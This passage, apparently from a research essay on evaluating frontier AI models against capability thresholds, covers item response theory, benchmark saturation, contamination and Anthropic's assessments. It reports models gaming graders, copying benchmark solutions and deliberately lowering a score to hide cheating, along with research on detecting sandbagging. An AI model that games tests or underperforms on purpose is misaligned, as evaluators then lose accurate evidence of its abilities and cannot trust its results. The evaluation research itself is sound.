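A general factor would also produce the correlation of 0.66, because a model that is good at everything will get high estimates for algebra on both benchmarks. To show that the profiles are real, Zhang and colleagues would have to subtract each model's overall level and check whether the remaining differences still agree across the two benchmarks.

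Their prediction test has a similar weakness. Given one question that a model got right and one that it got wrong, the 35-ability method gave the right one a higher chance of success about 80% of the time, even for questions it had not been fitted on. One-ability IRT scored 50%, the same as guessing. But the test assigned every new question the same difficulty, so one-ability IRT had to predict the same chance of success for all of them and could not do better. The 35-ability method could also use the questions' markings. If most models struggle with creative problems, for example, the marking alone shows that a question is probably hard, whichever model is answering.

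The approach is still attractive for thresholds because people could choose abilities that matter to a threat, such as troubleshooting a failed experiment, and write enough questions for each. Zhang and colleagues extended it to physics, chemistry and computer science, with 58 abilities for chemistry alone. They acknowledge that marking questions is laborious and partly subjective. A related method uses rubrics to rate each question's demands on 18 abilities.

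### How Anthropic judges biology now

Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed its biological thresholds mainly by expert judgement, and its September 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 gives the reasons in detail. For CB-1, the threshold for known weapons, Anthropic has automated tests with marks set in advance. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, where a score above 0.80 counts as notable. It scored 58% on a virology test with images, where experts average 22%. On another test, of evading the safety checks of companies that make DNA to order, it met all the criteria for only one of ten pathogens, far below the level of concern. Anthropic concluded that the model may have crossed CB-1 and, as with earlier models, treated it as if it had.

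For CB-2, which concerns novel weapons, Anthropic calls automated tests "necessary but not sufficient" and also relies on human judgment. Mythos 5.1 matched top American specialists on one such test, a task in designing RNA sequences that 57 people had also taken. Experts also worked through weapons scenarios with the model and rated its help from 0 (no better than a simple web search) to 4 (comparable to a world-leading expert). The median rating in biology was 2, and nobody gave a 4.

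In another exercise, five biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two of the biologists were plant disease specialists and three were general microbiologists. Graders could not reliably tell the specialist teams' plans from the generalist teams' plans, and the best generalist team outscored one of the specialist teams on every measure. This is evidence that the model can substitute for scarce expertise, at least on a defensive problem, and it points towards CB-2.

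Anthropic nevertheless found that Mythos 5.1 fell short, because of four weaknesses:

- It rarely came up with new ideas and tended to return to the same design.
- It showed poor strategic judgement, for example by reassuring users about real obstacles until they challenged it.
- It sometimes misrepresented what published studies had found.
- It gave confident estimates that turned out to be guesses, and made plans that ignored limits on space and staff.

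Anthropic considered these weaknesses disqualifying. Its manual assessment was non-compensatory, meaning that excellence at sequence design doesn't make up for being unable to judge which project will work. A higher general score therefore need not change the verdict, because a model can gain points for years on knowledge and well-defined tasks without improving in the ability that holds it back.

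The method also has problems. Experts can disagree widely. Two chemistry experts thought Mythos 5.1 was about as helpful as a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. The experts mostly used an earlier version with its safety training removed. Anthropic suspects this made the weaknesses worse, and was less confident as a result. Human trials are also slow and expensive. Anthropic skipped them for Opus 5 because it judged the model no more capable than Mythos 5. In November, most participants in the trials of Mythos 5.2 thought they could not have finished their task in time without the model, but Anthropic again found failures of judgement. Mowshowitz doubted that this method would give advance warning of a model that overcomes these failures.

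### Which dangers justify their own scale?

A general score suits the threshold for automated AI research better, or at least half of it. That half asks whether aggregate AI capabilities are advancing at twice the old speed, and aggregate capability is what a general index tries to measure. The other half asks whether models could replace Anthropic's researchers, and there the difficulty is the same as in biology. Opus 5 beat the best human results on all but two of Anthropic's automated research tasks, yet staff who used it every day found it far from able to replace senior colleagues. METR judged Mythos 5.2 a substantial step up from Fable 5.1 specifically on tasks whose results can be checked. (Fable 5.1 is the same model as Mythos 5.1 with stricter safeguards.)

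Hacking has the strongest case for a separate scale because it has many benchmarks, and many of them involve breaking into something, so what they test is close to the actual harm. In biology, a scale built from today's automated tests would measure abilities that leading models already have but not the ones they lack, and it would have rated Opus 5 and Mythos 5 as equals. Before building a biology scale, developers would need tests of judgement and originality that don't depend on a handful of experts.

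Narrower scales are also less precise. The ECI uses 41 benchmarks and the cyber index about fifteen. If all were equally informative, the smaller number would make the margin of error about 65% wider. One remedy is to combine the general and cyber scores. Suppose a model's general score suggests a cyber ability of 2, its cyber tests suggest 4, and both estimates have a standard error of 1. The best combined estimate is 3, with a standard error of 0.7. Combining the scores is more accurate on average, but if a model is unusually good at hacking, it pulls the estimate down towards what the general score suggests, and those are the models the threshold is meant to identify. A cautious developer would also look at the cyber estimate alone, and investigate if either it or the combined estimate came near the threshold.

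Separate scales also give a developer more choices about which benchmarks to use, how many axes to include and which assumptions to use to fix those axes. Each choice can move a model across a threshold. Publishing the choices before testing the model would limit the temptation to pick those that give a favorable result. More scales also produce more false alarms. If a safe model has a 5% chance of crossing any one threshold by luck, and the errors are independent, it has a 40% chance of crossing at least one of ten. That rate is tolerable when crossing a threshold leads to a closer look, as the results of an inexpensive test should, but much harder to defend when it automatically delays a release.

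## What happens when models outgrow the tests?

Whether a developer uses one scale or several, it can place a model accurately only if the model fails some of the items. Take a benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1 per index point, slightly steeper than WeirdML. The ECI's equation then rearranges to

C = 140 + 10 × ln(score / (1 − score))

When a model's score rises from 50% to 52%, the estimate of its capability rises by 0.8 points, compared with 5.3 points when the score rises from 95% to 97%. The last column of the table converts such gains into time, using the ECI's recent pace of about 14 points a year.

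| Rise in score | Rise in estimated capability | Equivalent progress |
|---|---|---|
| 50% to 52% | 0.8 | 3 weeks |
| 80% to 82% | 1.3 | 5 weeks |
| 90% to 92% | 2.5 | 2 months |
| 95% to 97% | 5.3 | 4½ months |
| 97% to 99% | 11.2 | 9½ months |

The response curve is almost flat near the top, so models of very different ability get similar scores. Random error in a score also shrinks near the ceiling, which partly offsets this problem, but grading errors don't shrink. If a grader rejects 2% of correct answers, a model that should score 50% loses one percentage point, which lowers its estimated ability by 0.4 index points. A model that should score 97% loses almost two percentage points, which lowers its estimate by 5.2 index points.

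A perfect score sets no upper limit on a model's ability. Anthropic ran Claude Mythos Preview ten times on each of 35 hacking challenges from Cybench, and it solved every one every time. (Anthropic had also found that its grading had marked some successful submissions as wrong.) Even if we count each challenge only once, 35 successes without a failure imply, with 95% confidence, a success rate above about 92% on similar challenges. This gives a lower limit on the model's ability, but a developer needs an upper limit to show that a model is below a capability threshold.

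### Faulty items and the true ceiling

If 5% of the answers in a benchmark's key are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores 95%. Programming benchmarks have a similar problem when their automatic tests are badly written. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel et al., 2026) cites OpenAI's finding that many of the SWE-bench Verified tasks that models often fail have tests that reject working solutions.

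Psychometricians can allow for this with a fourth parameter, the upper asymptote d:

P = c + (d − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here d is the highest chance of success any test taker can have on the item. Without it, a strong model's failure on an easy item counts as powerful evidence of low ability. For a model five units above an item's difficulty, with a discrimination of 1 and no guessing, the two-parameter formula gives a 0.7% chance of failure. Setting d to 0.95 raises that chance to 5.6%, so a failure lowers the ability estimate much less.

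For a whole benchmark, the equivalent step is to divide each score by the ceiling. Epoch AI did this for ExploitGym, treating 65% as a perfect score. The next table shows the result for the benchmark above, with its slope and difficulty kept fixed.

| Score | Capability if the ceiling is 100% | If it is 96% | If it is 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 140 | 141 | 141 |
| 90% | 162 | 167 | 169 |
| 94% | 168 | 179 | 185 |

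Ignoring the faulty items makes strong models look weaker than they are, so a model could cross a safety threshold unnoticed. The correction removes this bias only if the ceiling is known precisely. At a score of 94%, assuming a ceiling of 95% rather than 96% changes the estimated ability by about seven points, or half a year of progress. Someone therefore has to check the items by hand, and even then the score contains little information.

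### How many benchmarks have saturated?

Akhtar and colleagues studied 60 text benchmarks, most of them chosen because AI developers or researchers used them widely. They call a benchmark saturated if the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the maximum. They call it stagnated if those scores are indistinguishable but low, since a new kind of model may still score higher.

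To measure this, they take the gap between the best and fifth-best scores, divide it by its standard error to get R, and calculate

saturation = exp(−R²)

The result is 1 when the scores are equal and falls towards 0 as the gap grows. By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were highly saturated, with values of at least 0.7.

That count depends heavily on how the standard error is calculated. To keep a few huge benchmarks from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues calculated it as if each benchmark had only the square root of its real number of items. Suppose the best model scores 92% and the fifth-best 89% on a benchmark with 10,000 items. The benchmark's saturation is 0.59 if it is treated as having 100 items, but practically zero if all 10,000 are counted. When the team repeated the analysis with the real numbers of items, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation category,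 out of five, although their order changed little. The formula also doesn't check whether scores are near the ceiling, so some of the 29 benchmarks counted as saturated may have stagnated instead.

Their other results need similar caution. Larger benchmarks were less saturated, but this follows partly from the formula, because more items mean a smaller standard error. Benchmarks with hidden test questions were about as saturated as public ones, but only four of the 60 were hidden. Older benchmarks were somewhat more saturated, though not significantly so, and 43% of benchmarks less than two years old were already saturated.

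### Why linking tests only postpones the problem

An index such as the ECI can outlast any single benchmark because researchers can keep linking harder tests to older ones, and Epoch AI notes that the scale has no maximum. But researchers still need tests hard enough to measure the newest model. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, a model's score rises from 10% to 90% over 44 index points, which leading models cover in about three years at 14 points a year. With ARC-AGI's slope of 0.21, they cover that range of scores in 18 months. If progress became twice as fast, these periods would halve, so developers would run out of tests fastest during the acceleration they most want to measure.

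Adding more old tests is a poor substitute for adding harder ones. A model 30 points above a benchmark's difficulty scores about 95% if the slope is 0.1. If sampling is the only source of error, it takes five or six such benchmarks to measure the model's ability as precisely as one benchmark at the model's own level. With a slope of 0.2, it takes about a hundred.

Anthropic ran into this problem with its own index, the AECI, in April 2026. The index used hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and placed them on the same scale as about 300 models. Most of the benchmarks were below Mythos Preview's level, which widened the margin of error on the model's score. Anthropic called the supply of benchmarks at the frontier "still a bottleneck".

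A model can become too capable to receive a score. Epoch AI's indices for single domains, such as mathematics, include a model only if it scores between 5% and 95% on at least two benchmarks. The strongest model in a domain would therefore have no rating there if it scored above 95% on nearly all the benchmarks.

### An exhausted set of research tasks

Anthropic had used a set of automated research tasks to rule out dangerous ability in AI research. If a model failed tasks that such research would probably require, the company could conclude that the model was below the threshold. For several tasks, Anthropic had estimated how many hours of skilled human work a given score represented.

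| Task | Claude Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Highest mark, with human time where given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up a low-level program | 190× | 399× | 300× (40 hours) |
| Forecasting a time series (error, lower is better) | 5.8 | 4.55 | 5.3 (40 hours) |
| Speeding up language model training | 34× | 52× | 4× (4–8 hours) |
| Training a four-legged robot in simulation | 21.0 | 30.9 | 12 (4 hours) |
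| Writing a compiler for a new language | 66% | 77% | 90% (40 hours) |
| Internal research suite | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.6 |

Anthropic wrote that Mythos Preview exceeded the top human marks on all these tasks, but its own results show that the model passed only 77% of the complex compiler tests, short of the 90% mark. It therefore cleared the 40-hour mark on only two of the three tasks that had one. Anthropic still concluded that the suite could no longer show that a model fell short. This is reasonable, because one failed task out of six is weak evidence that a model can't speed up research. Instead, the company relied mainly on its staff's experience of working with the model.

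METR had the same difficulty two months later with Claude Mythos 5. METR (2026) gave the model 38 of its hardest software tasks to quickly find an upper limit on the model's abilities, but could not find one. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests. METR still thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. It based this judgment on trends in earlier models, information from Anthropic, and mistakes it had seen, such as misreading subtle instructions and focusing on the wrong measures of success. METR would have needed more hard tasks to set a limit from tests alone.

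### How long do harder tests last?

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 questions at the frontier of human knowledge. When it was published in early 2025, the best model scored 8%. In April 2026, Mythos Preview scored 56.8%, or 64.7% with tools such as web search, according to the online results summary *Humanity's Last Exam*. That November, less than two years after the exam was published, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

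The later gains look smaller even on a scale that allows for the curve. Without tools, the odds of a right answer rose about 15-fold in the 15 months to April 2026, or 3.5-fold every seven months. With tools, they rose only 1.6-fold in the following seven months. The remaining questions may be much harder, or some may have wrong answers in the answer key, but we can't tell which from the total scores.

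Developers already have harder tests. FrontierCode 2.0 tests whether a model's code is good enough to merge into a real open-source project. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) reports scores of 49.1% for Fable 5.2, 42.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 41.1% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. These scores are on the steep part of the curve relating ability to score, where a few percentage points correspond to only a small difference in ability. The comparison is imperfect because Fable ran at a higher effort setting than Carbon.

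But such tests are expensive. Fable cost an average of $44.70 per task at its highest setting, and scored lower than at the setting below. Writing the tasks also takes expert time. Akhtar and colleagues found that benchmarks made by experts were less saturated than others of similar age, which suggests that the effort is worthwhile. But harder tasks are often longer. Epoch AI's MirrorCode asks models to rebuild existing software, and Claude Opus 4.6 had rebuilt a 16,000-line program by April 2026, according to the forum post *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*. Tasks hard enough for later models may take people months, so few people will be available to check how hard they are.

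### Tasks without a ceiling

Anthropic stopped reporting research tasks scored from 0 to 1 because they no longer separated recent models. Apart from a compiler task scored by pass rate, the tasks it kept are ones where a model can always do better, such as making a program run faster. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* mentions that METR's assessment of Mythos 5.1 likewise included a contest to train a small language model on a limited budget.

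These tasks can still rank models that have passed every human mark, but it is hard to tell from the scores how much more able one model is than another. On the program task, Anthropic equated a 4× speed-up with one hour of human work, 200× with eight hours and 300× with 40 hours, so going from 200× to 300× takes far more work than going from 4× to 100×. Mythos Preview reached 399×, which is beyond the last mark, so nobody knows how many hours its score represents.

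The result also depends on the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and organises its work. With an experimental scaffold, the older Opus 4.6 reached 427×, better than Mythos Preview with the standard one. A score with no maximum also puts no limit on how much a model can gain by cheating. Mythos Preview found two new ways to cheat on these tasks. In one case it moved the computation outside the timed part of the program, and in another it found the grader's test data and trained its forecasting model on them. Anthropic excluded those attempts and had people check the top scores, although automatic grading was supposed to make such checks unnecessary.

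### Can adaptive testing help?

Adaptive testing can get more from existing items by picking them to suit each model. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes a version called ATLAS, built from the answers of more than 3,000 open models. ATLAS picks each item at random from the five most informative ones left, so that it doesn't rely on the same few items. It asks at least 30 items and stops when the standard error is small enough or when it reaches 500.

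ATLAS needed an average of 41 of the 5,600 items in HellaSwag, a common-sense test, to estimate ability with an average error of 0.157 on a scale from about −3 to 3. It also distinguished between strong models with nearly the same overall accuracy.

But an adaptive test can only use the items in its bank. With a discrimination of 1, it takes about 45 items at a model's own level to reach a standard error of 0.3. If the hardest items are four units below the model's level, it takes about 630, more than ATLAS allows. ATLAS also drops any item that all the models used to set up the test fail, because it doesn't help to compare them, but such items will be needed to measure later models. When Li and colleagues set up a science test using only models released before May 2024, the average error was 0.126 for later models, compared with 0.084 when they split the models at random.

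More recent methods extend adaptive testing without solving this problem. *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026) applies it to tasks with continuous scores instead of right or wrong answers. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026) estimates item difficulties from an AI agent's past runs. It also uses the IRT model to estimate the full pass rate, because the pass rate on the chosen items doesn't represent the whole benchmark.

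*Latency-Response Theory Model* (2025) gets more information from each item by using the length of a model's reasoning as well as its answer. On competition mathematics, this method needed fewer questions than ordinary IRT to estimate ability accurately. It could in principle separate two models that answer everything correctly. But developers can train a model to reason more briefly without making it more capable, so they could easily change where it falls relative to a threshold based on length.

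### Problems that nobody has solved

The most ambitious remedy is to include problems that no person or model has solved. These could measure models more capable than today's best, and some have solutions that are easy to check, such as a proof that a computer can verify. But they won't stay unsolved for long. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 solved two open problems in black hole physics in testing before their release.

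To place a model on a scale, evaluators also need to know how difficult each problem is. IRT can't estimate a problem's difficulty when every attempt at it has failed, because any sufficiently high difficulty would fit the data. Experts could estimate it instead, but on GPQA-Diamond their difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the problems were for AI models.

A better approach is to build a series of similar tasks that get harder in a measurable way. Suppose evaluators ask models to rebuild programs of increasing length, and find that each doubling from 1,000 to 16,000 lines adds one unit of difficulty. They could predict that a 64,000-line program, which no model has yet rebuilt, is two units harder than the longest one solved. The prediction might be wrong, because very long programs may require planning that shorter ones do not. But evaluators could still set a threshold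 between the solved and unsolved tasks before a model reaches it, and correct their difficulty estimates as models begin to succeed.

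## How do contamination and underperformance distort the estimate?

Even a test that is hard enough can give a wrong estimate of a model's ability. The estimate will be too high if the model has seen the items before, and too low if it refuses, holds back or runs with poor tools.

### How a leak moves the scale

Suppose a model would score 60% on a benchmark with a slope of 0.1 per index point, but it scores 80% because its training data included some of the answers. If the model took no other benchmark, its estimated capability rises by 9.8 points, or about eight months of progress at the ECI's recent pace.

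Scores on other benchmarks reduce the error. If the model also scores 60% on each of four clean benchmarks with the same slope and difficulty, the leak adds only 1.7 points. The error shrinks much less when the other benchmarks are nearly saturated. If the four clean benchmarks are easier and the model scores 95% on each, the leak still adds about nine points. Leaks therefore distort the estimate most when they affect the newest and hardest tests, which largely determine the estimates for leading models.

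The error can also affect the benchmark's estimated difficulty. Suppose every new model has a true capability of 150 and was trained on a benchmark whose true difficulty is 146. The models should score 60% but score 80%. How this affects the estimates depends on which results link the new models to older ones.

| Link between old and new models | Estimated difficulty of the leaked benchmark | Estimated capability of the new models |
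|---|---|---|
| Only the leaked benchmark, which old models took before the leak | 146 (correct) | 160 (too high) |
| Only a clean benchmark, because old models never took the leaked one | 136 (too low) | 150 (correct) |

If old models took a benchmark before it leaked into training data, their results set its difficulty, and the extra marks new models gain from the leak count as ability. If this raises the new models' ability estimates by ten points, any benchmark that only new models have taken will also be rated ten points too difficult, so adding harder tests won't reveal the mistake.

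If a clean benchmark fixes the new models' ability, the leaked benchmark looks easier than it is. A model that hasn't seen the answers and scores 60% then gets an estimated capability of 140 instead of 150 on this benchmark alone. Contamination in other models can therefore hide a dangerous model's capability. Real data usually contain both kinds of link, and the calculation splits the error between the ability and difficulty estimates.

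Psychometricians call this differential item functioning, which means that an item is easier for one group than for another of equal ability. The obvious check is to compare models trained before a benchmark came out with models trained afterwards. Xiao and Cheng (2026) tried this in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, but had too few suitable older models. In a set of 12 models and 11 benchmarks, nine of the benchmarks had no model that predated them. A larger set of 69 models included a few older ones, but they were too weak to compare fairly with the rest.

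### How much contamination is there?

Xiao and Cheng compared each model's answers to the original and paraphrased versions of an item. A model that has the skill should do about equally well on both, while one that memorised the item should do better on the original. Their data covered four older benchmarks, including GSM8K and MMLU.

To calibrate the method, Xiao and Cheng used small Llama 2 models that other researchers had deliberately trained on test items. This training gave the models an average advantage of 18.7 percentage points on the original wording. Models trained only on the legitimate training data had no advantage. Xiao and Cheng then ranked 47 public models by each version of the items. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. Only three of the 188 combinations of model and benchmark showed clear signs that one model had benefited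 more than its peers.

This result is more reassuring for leaderboards than for thresholds. The method measures models relative to each other, so it can't detect contamination that they all share. Shared contamination can still push every model towards a fixed threshold. Despite the paper's title, the evidence for inflated scores comes from earlier work, which reports inflation of a few to twenty percentage points. The public models also date from around 2024.

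Rewriting items can change their difficulty. Paraphrasing made HellaSwag harder, so even clean models scored 21 points higher on the original. Xiao and Cheng corrected for this, but a check without that correction would have flagged clean models as contaminated. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) warn in *Auditing the Audit* that implementation details can produce the conclusions of such audits, and that readers can't see these details in the published numbers.

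Another approach is to search for the questions online, as *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) did for 12 multiple-choice benchmarks. It found 47% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and 45% of those in MMLU. Ten models averaged 85% on the MMLU questions that were online and 75% on the rest. But on eight of the twelve benchmarks, the models did worse on the questions that were online. Popular study questions may be easier or harder than others, so the ten-point gap on MMLU isn't a reliable measure of memorisation. Removing the online questions left the ranking of the ten models unchanged.

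Benchmark makers can also keep some items private. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark whose tasks combine several kinds of thinking, estimates IRT abilities for 47 model configurations separately from its public and private items. The two sets of estimates correlate at about 0.97, and no configuration stands out as better on the public items. *MCP-Atlas* (2026), a test of how well models use software tools, has 500 public and 500 private tasks. OpenAI's models scored about 8.4 percentage points higher on the public half, compared with 5.2 for Google's, 4.8 for Anthropic's and 3.8 for open models. An easier public half could explain a gap that most models share, but not the differences between companies. Those differences might be a sign of exposure to the public tasks, though they come from only a few models per company.

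The clearest evidence of exposure comes from programming. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that three leading models, when questioned by GPT-5, could each reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of some of the benchmark's tasks. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required an option that the instructions never mentioned, but GPT-5.2's written reasoning included information about it from the software's release notes. A model can pass faulty items like this by recalling such details, but not by skill alone.

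OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. Some have tests so lax that unfinished solutions pass, which raises scores even without a leak.

Unlike outsiders, developers can search a model's training data for benchmark questions. When Anthropic searched Claude Mythos Preview's data, it found most of the questions and answers from CharXiv, a test of reading scientific charts. But when its staff rewrote 100 of the questions so that the answers changed, Mythos Preview and two rival models scored higher on the new versions than on the originals, which suggests that exposure had not helped much. Anthropic also found many of the images from another benchmark, MMMU-Pro, but could not write equivalent questions, so it left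 those results out.

Anthropic also estimated an upper limit on memorisation in BrowseComp, which asks models to find obscure facts online. Mythos Preview scored 86.9% with its tools. Without tools or time to reason, it scored 24.0%, or 15.1% counting only short responses, which left little room to work out an answer. If the model remembered 15.1% of the answers, it must have scored about 84.6% on the other questions. With a slope of 0.1, using that score instead would lower its estimated capability by 1.9 points.

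### Coaching and cheating

A developer can also raise a score without leaked items, by training a model on many tasks of the same type. The model does improve, but more narrowly than an index would suggest. Testing with paraphrased or private items can't reveal this, because the model does equally well on them. A better clue is a score far above what the model's other results predict. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) compares results across benchmarks to look for inflated scores after a benchmark's release, though either leaked items or targeted training could cause the inflation.

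Exploiting the grader is a separate problem, because the model gets the marks without doing the task. Both ways of cheating that Anthropic caught in Mythos Preview's research tasks exploited the grader.

Such cheating can be harder to spot when it produces a more moderate score. Anthropic had an older Claude model read 1,000 records of Mythos Preview's dangerous-capability tests, and a researcher reviewed the 20 most suspicious cases. In one of them, Mythos Preview had found the correct answers to a prediction task and could have cut its error to almost zero. Instead, it submitted a solution with an error of 0.89, reasoning that a near-perfect result would look suspicious. In four other cases, it found a way to cheat but chose not to and accepted a lower score.

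Public benchmarks have the same weakness. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models had copied solutions from the projects' edit histories. Stewart (2026) mentions in *The Epoch Brief* that GPT-6 Astra found a way to break Epoch AI's board-game benchmark. Unlike memorisation, such cheating usually leaves evidence in the record of what the model did. But it may become more common as models improve, since finding a flaw in a grader takes skill.

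### When a model scores below its ability

IRT estimates ability from what a model did, which may be less than it can do, often because of the test set-up. Mythos Preview scored 82% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, under the standard time limits. With time limits about four times as long and corrected versions of some tasks, it scored 92.1%. At a slope of 0.1, the increase equals 9.4 index points, almost as large as the effect of the leak in the first example. According to The Decoder, Epoch AI found that changing only the scaffold can shift a model's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 percentage points. Outside testers found that Mythos Preview's results on hacking tests were still improving when it reached the limit on how much text it could process.

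Refusals are a particular problem for tests of dangerous abilities because the tests ask for help that developers train models not to give. Anthropic therefore also runs its biological tests on a version of the model without this training.

A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. If it recognises a test, it could do badly to avoid the safeguards that a high score would bring. Anthropic's review of 1,000 records found one possible example, the prediction task with the error of 0.89. In that case, the model seemed to be hiding its cheating rather than its ability. The review depended heavily on the model's written reasoning, so it would be less likely to catch a model that left such plans out.

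For a threshold on dangerous abilities, scoring a model too low is much worse than scoring it too high, whereas on a leaderboard the two errors are about equally bad. A developer that overestimates a model adds unneeded safeguards or pays for more tests, but one that underestimates a model may release a dangerous one without protection.

Averaging over many benchmarks may also protect less against underperformance than against leaks. A leak can affect any benchmark, but refusals, and probably sandbagging, would be concentrated in dangerous subjects. If a model underperforms on five tests out of fifty, its general score will hardly change, but a specialised scale built from those five tests will reflect the full error.

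Evaluators can reduce the risk of underestimating ability by trying several set-ups and keeping the best result. This overestimates ability slightly, because the best result is partly luck. With five equally good set-ups, independent errors and a standard error of two points each, the best estimate is about 2.3 points too high on average. For a safety threshold, that error is usually acceptable.

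### Unusual patterns of answers

Sometimes a model's answers show that something is wrong. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested 192 models on eight benchmarks with 5,255 items in total. The benchmarks measure how safely models behave, not how capable they are, so a "right" answer might be refusing a harmful request or avoiding a common falsehood.

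Safe behaviour didn't reduce to one general factor. A single factor explained only 47% of the variance between models, while three factors, labelled refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained 77%. However, one version of parallel analysis supported only two factors. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so an average "safety score" combines results that tend to move in opposite directions.

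The researchers could also predict full results from very few items. Three fixed tests of 25 items each, under 2% of the total, recovered the three factors more accurately than random selections of the same size. On three of the benchmarks, about ten adaptively chosen items predicted the full score with 18% to 34% less error than ten random ones. With 50 items, however, random selection did at least as well as adaptive selection on five of the eight benchmarks.

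To find models that were behaving unusually, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used a person-fit statistic, which compares a model's answers with those that its estimated ability predicts. Suppose a test has ten easy items, on which a model has an 88% chance of success, and ten hard ones, on which it has a 12% chance. Getting nine easy items and one hard item right is normal. Getting four easy items and six hard ones right gives the same total, and under the Rasch model the same ability, but that set of answers is nearly 500 million times less probable. The statistic is

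l_z = (l − E) / S

where l is the logarithm of the probability of the model's answers, and E and S are the mean and standard deviation of l for a model of that ability. It is 0.3 for the normal pattern and −6.6 for the strange one.

In the experiment, the researchers told models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. Some models received this instruction for every item. Others were told to follow it only in their weakest category, or only when a certain phrase appeared. The statistic's cut-off would wrongly flag 10% of ordinary models.

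| When the model was extra cautious | Flagged by its answer pattern |
|---|---|
| In its weakest category | 90% |
| When the phrase appeared | 97% |
| On every item | 35% |

A model that is more cautious on every item answers much like an ordinary model that is stricter by nature, so its pattern of answers looks normal. The researchers caught 84% of these cases by giving the model 40 items and comparing the result with an earlier estimate of its ability. They caught 94% to 97% of all three kinds using both methods.

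Similar comparisons can detect whether a company has changed the model behind an online service. The researchers correctly identified 13 of 14 distinct models by matching answers to 500 items against earlier records. One service gave different results on 33.6% of TruthfulQA items after two months, when about 2% would have been normal. An evaluator could use this method to check that the model on sale still behaves like the one the developer assessed.

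These methods are less helpful for deciding whether a new model has crossed a capability threshold. A new model has no earlier estimate to compare with, and it may fall below the trend only because its training went badly. The experiment also covered only about 30 runs of each kind, all with models following instructions to seem safer rather than less capable. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained to evade detection might be harder to catch.

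An unusual pattern can also have an innocent cause. A model that specialises in one subject may solve hard items in that subject and fail easy ones elsewhere, just as a model that has memorised some of the answers may. Faulty questions produce unusual patterns too. Stanford AI Lab's *Fantastic Bugs* uses similar statistics to find them, and up to 84% of the questions it ranked as most suspicious were flawed. Evaluators therefore still have to read a model's answers to find out why it was flagged. They also need results for individual items, which an index such as the ECI doesn't use. With only total scores, they can look for benchmarks on which a model does much better or worse than its overall capability predicts.

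## Do scores stay comparable across model generations?

A score of 165 in 2028 may not represent the same ability as a score of 165 in 2026, because the scale itself may shift if a whole generation of models does unusually well on a benchmark. If only one model does unusually well, its own score may be wrong.

For scores to stay comparable, tests have to relate to ability in the same way for old and new models, a condition called measurement invariance. A 2024 model and a 2026 model with equal ability should have the same chance of success on any given item. If they don't, the item shows differential item functioning, which can have many causes, including leaked answers. The anchor items, which connect one generation's tests to the next, also have to keep the same difficulty over time. A change in an anchor's difficulty is called item drift.

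Item response theory (IRT) doesn't guarantee any of this. Truong and colleagues point out that its estimates are independent of the particular items and test takers only if the statistical model is correct. They consider differential item functioning a particular risk for AI because models differ in architecture, training data and training method, and so vary far more than a typical group of students.

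### How school testing programmes check

To test a whole exam for invariance, statisticians fit the same factor model to two groups of students, such as boys and girls. They first let the loadings differ between the groups, then require them to be equal, and finally also require students of equal ability to have equal expected scores on each part. If the fit gets clearly worse, the exam doesn't relate to ability in the same way in both groups.

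To check a single question, they match students from the two groups by total score and compare the groups' odds of answering it correctly. The Educational Testing Service, which runs the GRE, puts a question in its most serious category if one group's odds are about 1.9 times the other's and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

To check for drift, a testing programme repeats some of last year's questions, called anchors, in this year's exam and estimates their difficulties again from the new students' answers. If an anchor's difficulty has changed much more than the others', often by more than 0.3 or 0.5 units on the Rasch scale, the programme stops using it as an anchor.

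These checks all compare questions with one another, so they can't detect a change that affects every question equally. If every question becomes one unit easier for this year's students, their answers look exactly the same as if they had become one unit more able. Schools reduce this risk by keeping anchor questions secret, but many AI benchmarks are public.

Matching is also harder for AI models. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) explains that on translated benchmarks, the language itself changes how well a model performs, so it is unclear what "equal ability" means. Across generations, the difficulty is that hardly any 2024 models are as able as the leading 2026 models. An evaluator could match a small new model with a large old one, but they would differ in size as well as generation, and size affects how many facts a model knows.

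*Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) concludes that nobody can assume invariance even on MMLU, a general knowledge test, because developers fine-tune their models to different degrees and on different data. It objects to treating MMLU as a measurement but accepts that a leaderboard can still be useful for ranking models. A capability threshold needs more than a ranking because it compares a new model with a fixed point.

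### When tools change which items are hard

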